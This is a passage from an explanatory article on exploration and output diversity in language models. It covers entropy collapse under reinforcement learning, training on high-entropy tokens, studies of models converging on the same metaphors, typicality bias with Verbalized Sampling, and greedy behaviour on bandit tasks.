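The explanation of why entropy falls is more convincing. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.33. If the likely token leads to a reward and training raises its probability to 0.95, entropy falls to 0.20. If the unlikely token leads to a reward and training raises its probability to 0.2, entropy rises to 0.50. Cui and colleagues prove that the change in entropy depends on the covariance between a token's probability and the amount by which training raises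 its score. In their experiments this covariance stayed mostly positive, because the tokens the model already preferred were usually the ones that led to rewards.

A model can learn only from what it samples, which is mostly what it was already likely to write, as with the safe opening A in the earlier example. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the tokens in better-than-average responses cause most of the entropy collapse, and that confidence matched accuracy less well in models whose entropy collapsed further.

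To slow the collapse, Cui and colleagues limited training on the few tokens with the highest covariance. One version leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and the other applies a KL penalty to them. *Recipe* (2025), a guide for users of the training software verl, reports that the KL version raised Qwen2.5-32B's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent and kept entropy more than ten times higher. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose only from 38.6 to 40.6 per cent.

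These results show that some of the lost entropy was useful, but they don't show that the models tried more methods. Token entropy can stay high while the content becomes less varied, as in Olmo 3's stories. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training runs, describes one run in which entropy stayed high without direction and accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. It also reports that leaving out high-covariance tokens slowed collapse but did not always prevent it.

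### Training only where the model is unsure

If a few tokens decide which route a solution takes, training could concentrate on them. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and a fifth had an entropy above 0.672, which corresponds to a branching factor of about two. Entropy was high on average for words such as "however", "suppose" and "wait", and low for the ends of words and parts of formulas.

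The researchers call the high-entropy tokens forking tokens. Unlike in the resampling studies, a token counts as forking if the model is unsure which token to choose, whether or not the choice changes the answer. To test the importance of these tokens, the researchers varied the temperature separately for high-entropy and low-entropy tokens. Lowering it at high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at low-entropy tokens. Raising it at low-entropy tokens could produce nonsense.

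They then trained Qwen3 base models by reinforcement learning in two ways. One used all the tokens in each response, and the other used only the 20% with the highest entropy. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the top 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% |

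Training only on the 80 per cent of tokens with lower entropy left the smallest model performing much worse than ordinary training did. Training only on the high-entropy tokens helped the two larger models and made almost no difference to the smallest. The high-entropy tokens therefore seem to provide most of the useful learning signal.

The selective method also kept entropy higher during training, which the researchers interpret as better exploration. But entropy was also higher in the smallest model, where accuracy barely changed. The method also doesn't show that high-entropy tokens decide strategy, since Wang, Xu and colleagues found that few of them belong to planning phrases.

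Wang, Yu and colleagues also compared where the base and trained versions of the 14-billion-parameter model were uncertain. In the trained model's answers, 87 per cent of the positions in the top fifth by entropy were the same for both versions, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. Some overlap is inevitable, since any competent model can predict the end of a half-written word. The result still suggests that training mostly changes which options a model chooses at positions where it was already uncertain.

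In this experiment, training tended to raise entropy at the tokens where it was already high, which seems to contradict entropy collapse. The training method probably explains the difference. Standard training stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by about 20 per cent in an update. A token with probability 0.01 can reach only about 0.012, whereas a token with probability 0.8 can reach 0.96. Wang, Yu and colleagues used a method that raises the limit to 28 per cent, which gives rare tokens more room to grow. Entropy usually collapses if developers do nothing to maintain it, but they can partly prevent this.

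### The same metaphor from many models

Open-ended writing has no correct answer, so researchers usually compare the answers' embeddings, since pass@k doesn't apply. *Artificial Hivemind*, which found repeated passages within and across models, also measured similarity of meaning. For each of 25 models and 100 open-ended requests, it calculated the average similarity between 50 answers from the same model to the same request. This average exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases, on a scale where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair.

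The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers from all 25 models formed two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The paper suggests that shared training data, or training on text from other models, may explain why different models give similar answers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, question both the example and the threshold. They collected 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models and had a language model label each comparison. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4 per cent and a weaver in 13.6 per cent, and there were many rarer comparisons. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the figures total more than 100. In responses that the original researchers shared, rivers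 appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent.

So the answers had one dominant idea and a long tail, with no second large group. This is still conservative behaviour, especially since the effective number of comparisons was only 1.86 among answers that committed to a single metaphor. But answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

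Their objection to the threshold is more serious. *Artificial Hivemind* used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests as its reference point, but almost any two answers to the same request will be more alike than those. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded the 0.8 similarity threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after the correction.

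Neither study compared the models with people answering the same requests, so we can't tell whether the models converge more than people do. Both studies also tested only finished models, not their base versions. The results are therefore evidence that the models choose content conservatively, but not that reinforcement learning caused this.

### Raters who prefer the familiar

Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the prompting method *Verbalized Sampling* in 2025, attribute part of the loss of variety to the human preferences used to train the models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar (*typicality bias*), so a model learns to produce typical text even when other answers are as good.

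The formula for the best policy shows how this could work. Suppose raters find all the answers equally good but add a bonus of α · log π_ref(y) for familiarity, where π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the answer. The best policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β)

If three jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under the reference model and α is twice β, the exponent is 3 and the new probabilities are 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. Without the bonus, they would have kept their original probabilities. A small preference for familiar jokes can therefore narrow the distribution strongly, even if training reaches the best policy and samples every joke.

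Verbalized Sampling prompts the model for several answers with a probability for each, such as five jokes about coffee, and then draws one from the list. The model may give the same joke every time it is asked for one, but a list of five has to include others. The variety then appears within one response instead of across several. The model has its earlier jokes in context when it writes the next one, so it can avoid repeating them, which it can't do across separate samples.

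The stated probabilities may not be the reason Verbalized Sampling increases diversity. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with asking for all the answers at once, on questions with many valid answers. With up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8 per cent of the possibilities after the simple request and 68.6 per cent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 88.6 and 79.2 per cent. When the simple request also asked for probabilities, coverage fell to 84.3 per cent for GPT-4o and rose to 89.8 per cent for Llama.

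Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of models' answers, as measured by embeddings. The many rarer metaphors in their data came largely from five models that tended to offer several options. Tuned models can evidently still produce unusual answers that they rarely give when asked for only one.

### Trying an option that looks worse

In some tasks, a model has to explore to find out what works. A standard example is the *multi-armed bandit*, a set of slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. Suppose machine A pays half the time and machine B pays 70 per cent of the time. A greedy player tries each once and then always uses the one with the better average so far. There is a 15 per cent chance that A pays on its first try and B doesn't. A's average then stays above zero while B's stays at zero, so the player never tries B again.

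"Greedy" here refers to how a player chooses actions, and a model can be greedy in this sense however it samples its tokens. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, studied language models on bandit problems and noughts and crosses. They describe three weaknesses:

- **Greediness.** The model settles too early on the action that has done best so far.
- **Frequency bias.** The model favours actions that appear often in its context, even if they have done badly.
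- **The knowing-doing gap.** The model has the knowledge needed to choose well but does not act on it.

Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train models on reasoning the models had written. The models explored more, and they more often took the action their reasoning favoured. The researchers also tried standard ways to increase exploration, such as choosing an action at random a small fraction of the time. At a rate of 10 per cent, the unlucky player above would try B about five more times in 100 turns and would probably discover that B is worth choosing.

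Reinforcement learning made these models more exploratory, whereas in mathematics it usually makes models less exploratory. The two results concern different kinds of exploration. A bandit player who tries every machine in a fixed order explores thoroughly without any randomness, while one who picks a machine at random and stays with it never explores, even though the choice varies between runs. Testing an unfamiliar machine also leads to more reward later in the same game. In mathematics, each attempt is scored separately, so an unusual attempt that fails gets no reward, even if it would help someone who samples many answers.

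### Whether a model represents how exploratory to be

All these experiments measure behaviour, which depends on the task, the prompt and the training. They don't show whether a model has an internal setting for how exploratory to be. A model that lists several metaphors on request may simply be following the instruction, and a model with low entropy may have learned to be confident at each token separately. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* did look inside the models, but it studied features involved in arithmetic. Removing these features substantially reduced accuracy, while adding them to the base model recovered only a small part of the improvement from training.

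The nearest evidence for a general willingness to explore is Gurnee and colleagues' experiment with the "repeat" and "switch" representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but these concerned only the next choice. Such a willingness would have to apply across many turns and different tasks.

Researchers could look for an exploratory strategy by finding a direction in the hidden states that separates bandit games in which a model tests new machines from games in which it doesn't. Strengthening that direction should make the model try neglected machines in new games and change methods more readily in mathematics. Strengthening the direction would also have to do more than raising the temperature, which would produce some of the same behaviour without any strategy by adding randomness to every token.
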